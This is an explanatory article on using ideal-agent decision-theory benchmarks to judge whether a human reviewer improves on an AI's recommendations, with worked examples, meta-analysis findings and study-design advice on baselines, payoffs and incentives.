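# Using ideal-decision benchmarks to judge whether a human reviewer adds value to an AI

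## What it means for a human-AI team to do better

In many uses of artificial intelligence, the AI recommends and a person, the reviewer, decides. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer may read an application alongside a risk score. Reviewers take time and money, and organisations keep them in the hope that they will catch the AI's mistakes. They sometimes do, but they also sometimes overrule the AI when it is right, and the pair does worse than the AI would have done alone. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to measure whether the reviewer helps or hurts and how much the pair could still improve, by comparing the pair's results with those of an imagined agent who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

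The running example is an invented set of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The AI alone gets 800 right. The reviewer, who sees the AI's advice and then decides, gets 784 right. An unaided decision-maker, the same kind of person but without the AI, gets 700 right.

Whether the team "does better" depends on what it is compared with. Its 784 correct decisions are 84 more than the person makes alone, but 16 fewer than the AI makes alone. Compared with using the AI alone, someone is paying for a reviewer and getting 16 more mistakes.

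### Better than whom?

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses two separate inequalities to compare the team with the human and the AI. The first holds if the final decision is right more often than the human's own judgement, and the second holds if it is right more often than the AI's. The team of 784 satisfies the first but not the second. Researchers usually call the first result human augmentation. A team that satisfies both inequalities has complementary performance, which some papers call synergy.

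A human-AI team achieves complementary performance when it exceeds the better-alone baseline, which is the higher of the expected payoffs from always following the AI and from always following the unaided human. In the example, this baseline is 800. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, treat it as the minimum a team must exceed because anyone who knew the two track records could reach it without looking at individual cases.

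The right comparator depends on what would happen without the team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, note that most people who promote human-AI teams assume the team beats both members, because otherwise they would simply use the better one. They accept the human alone as the right comparator where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* goes further for medicine, saying the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it. That question is correct for a hospital that must have a physician sign every diagnosis, but wrong for one trying to find out whether the physician's review is worth having. There, it would make the team of 784 look like a plain success.

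### How real teams score

The 2024 review is also the main source of numbers on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept only those that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since one experiment can test several groups or score several measures. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

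On average, the teams performed well above humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but below the better of their two members (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The average team in these experiments therefore resembles the invented one. The second comparison sets the bar a little too high, especially in small experiments, because the better member is picked after the fact from measured averages, and luck helps whichever member comes out on top.

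The average also combines very different results, and two features of the experiments were associated with much of the variation. The first was the type of task. When people chose among fixed options, the teams did worse than their better member working alone (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval included zero. About 85% of all the effect sizes came from decision tasks, so the overall loss mostly reflects how teams did on those tasks.

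The other feature was which member was stronger. When the human alone beat the AI alone, the team beat both, with g = 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the team fell short of it, with g = −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
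| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A reviewer who followed the AI in some disagreements, with no skill at choosing which, would score somewhere between the AI alone and the human alone. The hotel result is consistent with that, but the bird result isn't, because people could only have reached 90% by siding with the AI in the right cases. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to defer. Campagner and colleagues, who analysed seven clinical case studies, propose another mechanism, the "dominance trap". When the AI is much stronger, people stop correcting it, and the team loses the corrections that could have made it better than the AI alone. The two accounts may apply to different teams.

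A much larger 2026 review by the team behind the 2024 review found the loss again, although the earlier results had given some reason to hope it was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only experiments with generative AI, and AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. By late October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

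Only 171 of those 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, came from experiments that had measured the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. The review's checks of its automated pipeline covered only 30 papers per stage, so individual entries may contain errors. Still, the results agree in direction across two nearly separate bodies of research on mostly different kinds of AI. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed work, the models in it tend to be older than those now in use. If the AI's lead over people on decision tasks keeps growing, more teams will fall into the group where the 2024 review found losses.

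The way researchers run the experiments may explain part of the loss. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only 10 told participants whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, people have little chance to learn when to follow the AI. Estimated synergy was −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also gave explanations, with estimates of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, but the latter came from only 24 effect sizes. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these gaps. Still, the averages mostly describe participants who saw a median of 30 cases in one sitting, which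 is very different from working with a system for a year and seeing the outcomes, as a reviewer might.

Medicine shows the same pattern, though the evidence is thinner. In the randomised trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians working on diagnostic cases scored 75% with traditional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the gap between it and the teams was not statistically significant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible studies. In those that also tested the AI alone, the team did not always beat it. A meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, as summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed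 both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Human-AI teams do sometimes outperform both the human and the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with the help of a conventional planning algorithm, and some of them also had a language model's recommendation. The full team averaged 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements, a gain of about 10%. The "human-only" group already had the algorithm, so the team beat a stronger baseline than most such teams face.

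### The parts of a decision

Comparing a team with its own members doesn't show how well the team uses its information. Both members may be using theirs badly, so the team can beat them and still waste most of what it has. Counting right answers treats all mistakes alike, even though a missed tumour does more harm than an unnecessary second scan. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that a reviewer who prevents a few very harmful errors may be worth keeping even when the AI is more accurate on average.

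Decision theory deals with both problems by spelling out what a decision consists of. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give a version meant for experiments:

- The **state** is the fact, unknown at the time of decision, that determines how well each action turns out.
- An **action** is one of the options open to the person deciding.
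- The **payoff** is the score an action receives once the state is known.
- A **signal** is any information available before the decision, such as the features of the case or an AI's recommendation.

A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of signal and state. It determines both the prior, which is the probability of each state before any signal arrives, and the posterior, which is the probability of each state after a particular signal. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state is the probability of that signal and state occurring together divided by the overall probability of the signal.

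An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by the probability of the state that produces it. The ideal agent knows the joint distribution, updates from prior to posterior by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

In the 1,000 cases, the state is the true answer, the actions are "yes" and "no", and the payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Expected payoff therefore equals accuracy, which is 0.784 for the reviewer. With unequal payoffs, the two measures differ, as a smaller example shows.

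### An umbrella and a forecast

Someone leaving the house must decide whether to take an umbrella. The payoffs below come from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| No umbrella | 0 | −100 |
| Umbrella | −50 | 0 |

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Without a forecast, the ideal agent has only this prior, so it must do the same thing every day. The expected payoff is 0.3 × (−100) = −30 if it never takes the umbrella and 0.7 × (−50) = −35 if it always does. Never taking it is better, so the no-information baseline is −30.

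Now add a forecast. It predicts rain on 40% of days, and on those days rain has a probability of 0.6. On the other 60% it predicts dry weather, and rain has a probability of 0.1. Over 100 typical days, that gives:

| | Dry days | Rainy days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Forecast of dry weather | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The posteriors come straight from the rows: 24/40 = 0.6 and 6/60 = 0.1. After a forecast of rain, going without the umbrella has an expected payoff of −60 and taking it has one of 0.4 × (−50) = −20, so the ideal agent takes it. After a forecast of dry weather, taking it would come to −45 and leaving it comes to −10, so it stays at home. Averaged over both kinds of day, the ideal agent gets

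0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × (−10) = −14.

The forecast has raised the best achievable payoff from −30 to −14, so it is worth 16.

Even the ideal agent carries an umbrella for nothing on 16 days in 100 and gets soaked on 6. Those are not errors of judgement, because nobody with only this forecast could have told those days from the others. Hullman and colleagues also use an umbrella example to argue that a choice should be judged by whether it had the highest expected payoff given what the person knew, not by whether it then rained. By the same standard, a reviewer who follows sound advice that turns out to be wrong has not made an error of judgement.

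The two figures also give a scale for measuring real people's decisions. A person might always leave the umbrella at home after a dry forecast but remember it only half the time after a forecast of rain. Their expected payoff is 0.4 × (−40) + 0.6 × (−10) = −22, so they gain 8 of the 16 points on offer, or half the value of the forecast. Someone who carries the umbrella every day to be safe gets −35, which is worse than the best choice without a forecast.

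Information has no value here unless it changes what the agent does. With these payoffs, taking the umbrella is the better choice only when the probability of rain exceeds one third. A weaker forecast that moved the probability to 0.33 on some days and 0.28 on the rest would carry information about the weather but have no value, because the ideal agent would leave the umbrella at home either way. Similarly, an AI's recommendation can be informative but have no value for a decision.

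### Where the yardstick comes from

This approach originated outside AI. Its account of good choice under uncertainty comes from statistical decision theory, and its treatment of signals comes from information economics. Guo and colleagues take their model of information from the statistician David Blackwell's 1951 work on comparing sources of information by the decisions they make possible. Perception researchers have long used a similar method, called ideal observer analysis, to compare human performance with how well a perfect Bayesian agent could do with the same stimulus. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to experiments on charts and added the no-information baseline to give the scale a bottom as well as a top. Several of the same researchers then applied it to people who receive advice from an AI.

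The ideal agent sets an upper bound on performance and is not a theory of how people think. Wu and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not depend on people behaving ideally. Whether a reviewer works by intuition, by checklist or by tossing a coin, they will not on average beat an ideal agent who has the same signals. A reviewer can still beat the benchmark for a while by luck, and a doctor who has spoken to the patient may beat a benchmark calculated from the scan alone.

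The solo scores, 800 for the AI and 700 for the unaided human, don't show how often the human is right when the AI is wrong, so we need the ceiling to judge the reviewer's 784 right answers. If the human's 700 correct cases all lie within the AI's 800, a reviewer choosing between the two answers could never improve on the AI. But if they include all 200 cases the AI gets wrong, the reviewer could have got all 1,000 right, and 784 is a poor result.

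## Specifying the decision and designing the study

A researcher can't calculate that ceiling from final answers alone. They first have to specify the possible states, the available actions, the payoff rule, the signals people see, and the process that generates the cases. It is best to do this before the study starts, because some omissions can't be repaired afterwards.

### A re-arrest study

Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical study that works well as a template. Two hundred people each read 20 profiles of defendants and predict, without help, whether each defendant will be re-arrested. They then go through the same 20 profiles again, this time with an AI's prediction and an explanation of it, and give their final answers, for a total of 4,000 final decisions. Half the participants get one style of explanation and half get another.

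| Element | In the re-arrest study |
|---|---|
| States | A re-arrest within a set period, or none |
| Actions | Predict "yes" or "no" |
| Payoff rule | $0.50 for a correct final answer, nothing for a wrong one |
| Signals | The profile, the AI's prediction and explanation, and the participant's own first answer |
| Case-generating process | Random draws from a population of defendants, each with a profile, an AI prediction and an outcome |

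Small choices in this table change what counts as a good answer. If the instructions don't give the period, someone with two years in mind will say "yes" more often than someone with six months in mind, even if they read every profile the same way. The payoff rule matters just as much, because it sets the probability above which the ideal agent says "yes". Here a false alarm and a missed re-arrest carry the same penalty, so that threshold is 50%. Unequal payoffs would move it, as in the umbrella example, where it was one third.

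The case-generating process is the easiest element to overlook, because researchers often pick cases for convenience. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses tasks on which unaided people should get 60–70% right, which leaves room for advice to help. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave veterinary radiologists extra X-rays of the kind that experts had disagreed about most. Both are reasonable ways to study how people use advice, but a benchmark calculated from such cases applies to that mix, not to the mix reviewers see in their ordinary work.

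The study also needs many different cases. If all 200 participants saw the same 20 profiles, the study would have 4,000 decisions but only 20 outcomes, far too few to estimate how accurate the AI is. Drawing new profiles for each participant avoids this, but detailed profiles may then never repeat, and an ideal agent that "learns" from one-off cases will look as if it knows every answer. The researcher should therefore decide in advance which features to group together.

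### What participants need to know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) say in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that a researcher may call people's decisions flawed only if participants had enough information for an ideal agent in their position to find the best action. That means knowing the actions, the states and the payoff rule, and enough about how signals relate to states to work out the posterior.

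Suppose the instructions in the re-arrest study say only that the AI is right 80% of the time, both for people who are re-arrested and for people who aren't. If 10 defendants in 100 are re-arrested, the AI flags 8 of them and also 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 warnings (31%) are right, so without other evidence the best answer is "no" even when the AI predicts "yes". If 50 in 100 are re-arrested, the AI flags 40 of them and 10 of the others, so 80% of its warnings are right and the best answer is to follow them. A participant who doesn't know the base rate can't tell which situation they are in, so the researcher has no grounds for calling it over-reliance if they follow a warning when the best answer is "no".

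One remedy is to tell participants the base rate and show them some past cases with their outcomes. Another is to tell them how likely this particular prediction is to be right, given both the case and what the AI predicted. They then don't need the base rate. A vague label such as "the model's confidence" isn't enough, because participants can't tell what the number is conditional on.

When the task is fully specified, a shortfall has a limited set of causes. People may start from the wrong base rate, misread the signal, combine the two badly, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. They may also have misunderstood the instructions, so any test for one of these errors also tests whether the instructions worked.

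Hullman and colleagues coded 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from an earlier survey to see how often published research meets this standard. The standard applied to 39, since the others asked about matters with no right answer, such as musical taste. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

| Did participants have enough information to find the best action? | Studies |
|---|---|
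| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Only in some conditions | 3 |
| Unclear from the paper | 4 |
| No | 25 |

So at most 14 of the 39 studies could support their conclusions in full or in part, and only 10 clearly could. These counts come from the final version of the paper; an early draft reported 6 of 35. Two authors split the coding and discussed the hard cases, so another team might classify a few studies differently, but it would take many such changes to alter the overall result. Even studies that gave enough information rarely compared participants with the best attainable score. Many treated 100% accuracy as the target when no ideal agent could have reached it.

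A randomised study with vague instructions can still show that people are more accurate with an AI than without it. In the running example, 784 right answers are fewer than 800 whatever the reviewer knew. But if the instructions were vague, the researcher can't blame the difference on the reviewer's judgement.

### The objection from realism

Researchers sometimes leave details out on purpose, because a loosely described task can seem closer to real life, where people rely on experience and their own ideas of what matters. A judge, for example, isn't given a base rate and a payoff table.

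Hullman and colleagues reply that people don't bring their real goals into an experiment. A voter may go to the polls to feel like a good citizen, but is unlikely to have that motive in an online task with a made-up candidate. Participants instead guess what the researcher wants, and their guesses differ. In a January 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman calls the result "heterogeneity by design". There's no reason to expect the mix of guesses in a study to match the mix of motives in a courtroom, and the researcher can't separate differences in guesses from real differences in how well people decide.

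This seems right as an argument against vagueness. It doesn't show that results from a well-specified task will carry over to real work, and the authors don't claim it does; they call that step a leap of faith. Some jobs are also hard to specify. One reader of the blog post, who works on predicting when hospital patients will deteriorate, pointed out that the possible responses range from hanging a bag of fluids to calling the resuscitation team. A hospital that wants a benchmark would have to choose a narrower decision, such as whether to call a senior doctor within the hour, and the result would cover only that decision.

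Expertise is a harder problem because a judge or radiologist knows things the researcher never told them, and that knowledge is often the reason for having a reviewer. Hullman and colleagues suggest treating the person's own prediction as one more signal. The researcher then needs to know what the expert would have predicted without the AI, but not the knowledge behind that prediction.

### Recording the reviewer's own judgement first

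Participants in the re-arrest study answer before they see the AI's prediction. Without those first answers, the records would show when a reviewer's final answer differed from the AI's, but not when the reviewer disagreed at first and then switched to the AI's answer. A reviewer who agreed with the AI in 90% of cases might have reached the same view independently or might have accepted its predictions without thinking. Researchers also need the first answers to calculate the reliance level, which counts only cases where the AI and the reviewer's first judgement differ, and the adoption benchmark, which requires the human's recommendation for each case.

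Comparing people's first and final answers can show how they respond to an AI, which final accuracy alone would hide. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets from areas including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, and found that people initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. People mostly stuck with their first answers, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right.

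The same figure is useful for planning. If participants in the re-arrest study disagreed with the AI a third of the time, only about 1,300 of the 4,000 decisions, or six or seven per person, would provide any evidence about reliance. That may be enough to describe the group, but it's very little for judging an individual reviewer.

First answers also let researchers measure more finely how much the AI influences reviewers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave a baseline assessment and later a second one with AI output. In the second, they weighted their own baseline slightly more than the AI's output, but they moved towards the AI whether or not doing so improved their answer.

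Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output may change the behaviour that the study is meant to measure. Fogliato and colleagues randomly assigned 19 veterinary radiologists to see the AI's findings either with the X-ray or only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who answered first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely revised their diagnoses, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and found the AI less useful. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study was small and used deliberately difficult images. The earlier studies that Fogliato and colleagues review had mixed results: one found slightly better predictions when people answered first, one found no difference, and one found that people followed wrong advice less often.

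If a clinic plans to show the AI's findings immediately, a study that asks doctors for their own answer first may underestimate how much the clinic's doctors will follow the AI. A sensible compromise is to have most participants answer first and show a smaller random group the findings from the start. If the two groups have similar accuracy and agree with the AI at similar rates, asking first probably made little difference.

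The template has two further weaknesses. First, participants see each case twice, so some of their improvement may come from the second look rather than from the AI. Adding a group that sees each case twice without the AI would show how much. Second, participants are paid only for their final answers, so they have little reason to work hard on their first ones. Careless first answers understate how well people do unaided, which can make the AI seem more helpful than it is. Paying for one of the two answers, chosen at random after the session, gives participants a reason to take both seriously.

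Randomising whether the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation can also remove the need to ask for a provisional decision first. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge decided between cash bail and release on a signature bond, with a risk-score recommendation shown or withheld at random. Each case yields a decision with the recommendation or one without it, never both, so researchers can compare averages but can't tell which decisions the recommendation changed.

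### Checking the gap before recruiting anyone

A study can do all this and still show nothing if even the ideal agent gains almost nothing from the signals. Wu and colleagues recommend calculating the ideal agent's payoff with and without the signals before recruiting participants. This calculation requires no human data if the researcher controls how the cases arise.

One example is an experiment by Kale and colleagues on how to draw uncertain forecasts. Participants manage a fantasy sports team and decide whether to pay 1 million in game money for a new player. Winning is worth 3.17 million. The team has a 50% chance of winning without the player, and a chart shows how much the player would help. Without the player, the expected winnings are half of 3.17 million, or about 1.58 million. Hiring is worthwhile only if 3.17p − 1 is greater than 1.58, where p is the probability of winning with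 the player, so p must be above roughly 81.5%.

Across the charts in the study, the average probability of winning with the new player was 80.5%, very close to the break-even point. An agent who never looked at a chart would therefore do about equally well by always hiring or never hiring, earning about 1.57 million per decision. An agent who read every chart perfectly would earn 1.77 million, so the charts could add at most 0.20 million per decision on average.

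The next step is to convert game money into real pay. In this experiment, an ideal agent could expect $1.66 without using the charts and $2.17 using them. Proper use of the charts therefore raised expected pay by about 31%, which Wu and colleagues consider a reasonable incentive.

They contrast it with an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used charts of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. Someone who always left at the same well-chosen time, without looking at any chart, would get between 90% and 96% of the best possible score. Looking at the charts added only 2% to 7% to their pay. The original paper reported that with one type of chart about 80% of decisions scored above 90% of the optimum, which is less impressive given how well a person could score without a chart.

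Studies of reviewers need to check two gaps. Suppose 30% of the defendants in the re-arrest study are re-arrested, the AI is right 75% of the time, and a pilot suggests that an ideal agent choosing between the AI's answer and the participant's would be right 78% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they're not unusual for this kind of task. With 20 cases at $0.50 each, the expected pay is:

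| Strategy | Correct out of 20 | Pay at $0.50 per correct answer | Pay at $1.50 per correct answer after the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "no" | 14 | $7.00 | $6.00 |
| Always copy the AI | 15 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Choose ideally between own answer and the AI's | 15.6 | $7.80 | $8.40 |

Under the original scheme, a participant who copies the AI and stops reading the profiles gives up at most 30 cents, or 4% of their pay. Few people would read 20 profiles carefully for that. The last column follows Wu and colleagues' suggestion to subtract an amount that almost everyone would earn anyway and pay more for what remains. Copying the AI still earns $7.50, but choosing ideally now earns 12% more. The amount subtracted should stay below nearly everyone's score, because people who expect no bonus have nothing to lose by guessing.

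Better pay doesn't widen the accuracy gap, which here is only three percentage points. Even if all 4,000 decisions were independent, the comparison with the AI would have a random error of around 0.7 points, so a reviewer group that captured a third of the available gain would be hard to tell from one that captured none. If the AI is so far ahead that the human's answers hardly ever improve on the AI's, as Guo and colleagues found for one well-known experiment on fake hotel reviews, the researcher should change the task or the AI before spending money on participants.

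### Paying for the behaviour under study

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions that used crowdworkers and found that researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they paid. Of the 88 studies that described the parts of their payment scheme, 47 combined a base payment with a bonus, and most of the rest paid only a base amount. Hullman and colleagues found that 14 of the 39 studies they examined paid everyone the same whatever they answered, which gives an ideal agent no reason to prefer one answer to another.

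Paying reviewers a flat rate in a study could make them seem less willing to override the AI than they would be in a job where mistakes have consequences for them. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), financial stakes made participants more likely to override the AI and improved their accuracy when they had its advice.

Paying for accuracy can encourage participants to copy the AI. As *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out, the usual scheme pays the same for a correct answer whether the participant worked it out or copied it. In the running example, where the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, copying earns more and takes less effort. The paper tests extra bonuses meant to make independent work worthwhile. Such bonuses may be useful, but they change the payoff rule, so the benchmark has to include them.

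Only 7 of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues examined scored answers by the same rule they used to pay participants. If the two rules differ, a participant can do what the pay rewards and still appear biased in the analysis. The one safe exception is to ask for probabilities and pay by a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives an honest report the highest expected score, so the researcher can later apply other payoffs to the stated probabilities.

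A common proper rule pays 1 minus the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 for none. Someone who believes the probability is 70% and says so expects 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79. If they say 100% instead, they expect 0.70. Without the squaring, they would expect 0.58 for answering honestly and still 0.70 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Probabilities also carry more information than yes-or-no answers, which are the same for someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 99% sure.

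### Design checklist

| Design choice | Common mistake | Likely symptom in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Define the state | No time limit or rule for what counts | Participants rank cases alike but differ widely in how often they say "yes" |
| Choose the actions | Only yes-or-no answers | No way to tell a wrong belief from a wrong choice |
| State the base rate | Participants have to guess it | Large differences between people that shrink if they get feedback |
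| Describe the AI's accuracy | The stated figure doesn't match the study's cases | With feedback, reliance drifts during the session |
| Sample the cases | Too many hard ones | The AI and the humans both score below their usual record |
| Group the signals | Every case is unique | The benchmark comes out close to 100% |
| Record first judgements | Only final answers kept | High agreement with the AI that could be deference or coincidence |
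| Pay for first judgements | Money only for final answers | First answers are quick and worse than those of a separate unaided group |
| Test the effect of asking first | No group sees the advice immediately | Few revisions, with no way to tell whether the procedure caused them |
| Match pay and scoring | One rule for pay, another for analysis | "Errors" that lean in the direction the pay rewards |
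| Reward use of the signals | Flat pay or a tiny bonus | Fast answers and scores near the no-information baseline |
| Check the gap | The benchmark barely exceeds the baseline | All displays and reviewers score about the same |

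## Calculating the baseline and the benchmark

Once a study has recorded the features, both recommendations and the outcome of every case, finding the most the reviewer could contribute is mostly arithmetic. Guo and colleagues' 2024 paper on reliance simplifies the calculation by giving the ideal agent a different decision from the participants'. Participants in the re-arrest study choose between "yes" and "no", while the ideal agent chooses, for each case, whether to submit the AI's answer or the one the human gave before seeing the AI's.

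### The formulas

Write y for the correct answer, A for the AI's recommendation and H for the human's unaided answer. The better-alone baseline is then

R∅ = max { E[S(A, y)], E[S(H, y)] }

S(A, y) is the payoff from submitting the AI's recommendation when the correct answer is y, and S(H, y) is the corresponding payoff for the human's answer. E is the expected value over all the cases the case-generating process could produce. Max is the larger of the two expected values. The subscript ∅ (the empty set) means the agent sees no signal before it chooses.

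The adoption benchmark is

R = E { max ( E[S(A, y) | v], E[S(H, y) | v] ) }

Here v is the signal, made up of the case's features and both recommendations. The bar means "given", so the two inner averages cover only cases with that signal. The outer E averages over signals, weighted by how often each occurs. The conference version of the paper also includes Guo and colleagues' "explanation" term in v. This makes no difference to an ideal agent if the explanation contains nothing new about the state.

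The difference between the two,

Δ = R − R∅,

is the most that choosing case by case can add to always following the better of the two.

The baseline, R∅, averages each adviser's payoffs over all cases and then picks the better adviser. The benchmark, R, uses the same payoffs but picks the better adviser for each signal before averaging. R can't be lower than R∅, because the agent could pick the same adviser for every signal. It is higher only if the signal identifies some kind of case in which the adviser with the lower overall average has the higher expected payoff.

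This group's papers use "baseline" in two senses, so readers should check which one each paper means. Wu and colleagues originally used the word and the symbol R∅ for the no-information baseline. The 2024 paper applied both to the choice between two advisers, where someone who knows nothing about the case can only follow the same adviser every time. This gives the better-alone baseline. Later papers, including *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), returned to the no-information meaning. If "yes" is correct in half of the 1,000 cases, the no-information baseline is 0.50 and the better-alone baseline is 0.80. Using the first in place of the second would overstate what a reviewer can add by 0.30.

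The no-information baseline can be higher than the AI's accuracy. In the earlier example where 10 defendants in 100 are re-arrested, always predicting "no" is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI.

### The 1,000 cases

The AI is right in 800 cases and the unaided human in 700. Both are right in 600 cases, only the AI in 200, only the human in 100, and neither in 100. Because these are yes-or-no decisions, the two disagree only in the 300 cases where one is right and the other is wrong.

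Without other information, the ideal agent would judge the AI twice as likely as the human to be right in every disagreement, so it would always follow the AI. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and Δ would be zero. The agent couldn't benefit from the 100 cases that only the human got right, because it couldn't tell which ones they were.

Now suppose a visible feature divides the disagreements into 200 routine cases and 100 unusual ones. In lending, for example, the unusual cases might be applicants with irregular incomes. The AI is right in 170 of the routine disagreements (85%) but in only 30 of the unusual ones (30%). The ideal agent therefore follows the AI in routine cases and the human in unusual ones. Where the two agree, there is nothing to choose between, and 600 of the 700 shared answers are right. In the formula, this gives

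R = 0.7 × (600/700) + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.84.

The baseline is 0.80 and the benchmark is 0.84, so a reviewer who chooses between the two answers can add at most 0.04, or 40 more right answers in 1,000. The reviewer actually scored 0.784, which is 0.056 below the benchmark. The reviewer may have followed the AI too often, too seldom, or in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues suggest using Δ as a unit when comparing scores. If Δ is 0.04 and reviewers score 0.82 with one style of explanation and 0.81 with another, the small difference of 0.01 is still a quarter of the available gain. This ratio becomes unreliable when Δ is tiny. With a Δ of 0.002, two extra right answers in 1,000 would count as 100% of the available gain, so it is best to report the raw difference as well.

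### Why hindsight sets the bar too high

At least one of the two advisers is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, but 0.90 is too high a ceiling for the reviewer's accuracy because reaching it would require knowing who is right in every disagreement. The human is right in 30 of the 200 routine disagreements, and nothing the reviewer can see distinguishes those 30 from the other 170. The best choice is therefore to follow the AI in all 200, which still leaves the reviewer wrong in 30.

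*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports a version of this table with real data. It compares GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with the majority answer of human participants on 952 test questions about knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception.

| Who was right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 390 |
| Only the AI | 266 |
| Only the humans | 85 |
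| Neither | 211 |

The AI alone scored 68.9% and the humans 49.9%, and at least one of them was right on 77.8% of the questions. Xu and colleagues then sent each question to the AI or the humans depending on how confident each was, using cut-offs they had set on separate questions. This scored 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, whereas choosing correctly between the AI and the humans every time would have added 85. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in finding its mistakes.

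The 69.3% shows that a sensible rule may capture little of the hindsight figure. It isn't the adoption benchmark, because an agent that also used the content of the questions might choose better.

### When the reviewer can reject both answers

Guo and colleagues' benchmark is an upper limit only for participants who always submit either their own first answer or the AI's, although the paper describes it as a limit for any participant in the experiment. Even in a yes-or-no task, a reviewer whose first answer matches the AI's can reconsider and submit the opposite answer.

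Suppose a further visible mark, such as a document that looks altered, appears in 50 of the 700 cases where the advisers agree, and their shared answer is wrong in 40 of those 50. An agent that may only choose between the advisers must still give the shared answer, but one that may reject both gives the opposite answer in all 50 cases, gaining 40 right answers and losing 10.

| Kind of case | Cases | AI right | Human right | Best choice between the two | Best free choice |
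|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, no mark | 650 | 590 | 590 | 590 | 590 |
| Agree, marked | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Disagree, routine | 200 | 170 | 30 | 170 | 170 |
| Disagree, unusual | 100 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 840 | 870 |

The full-information benchmark is therefore 0.87. Its formula is the same as the one for R, except that the maximum covers every available action and not only the two recommendations:

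E { max over all actions a of E[S(a, y) | v] }

A benchmark that also allows decisions other than copying an adviser can't be lower than the adoption benchmark if both use the same signals, because copying either adviser is still allowed. A reviewer could score 0.85 in this example, but only by catching some of the mistakes both advisers made.

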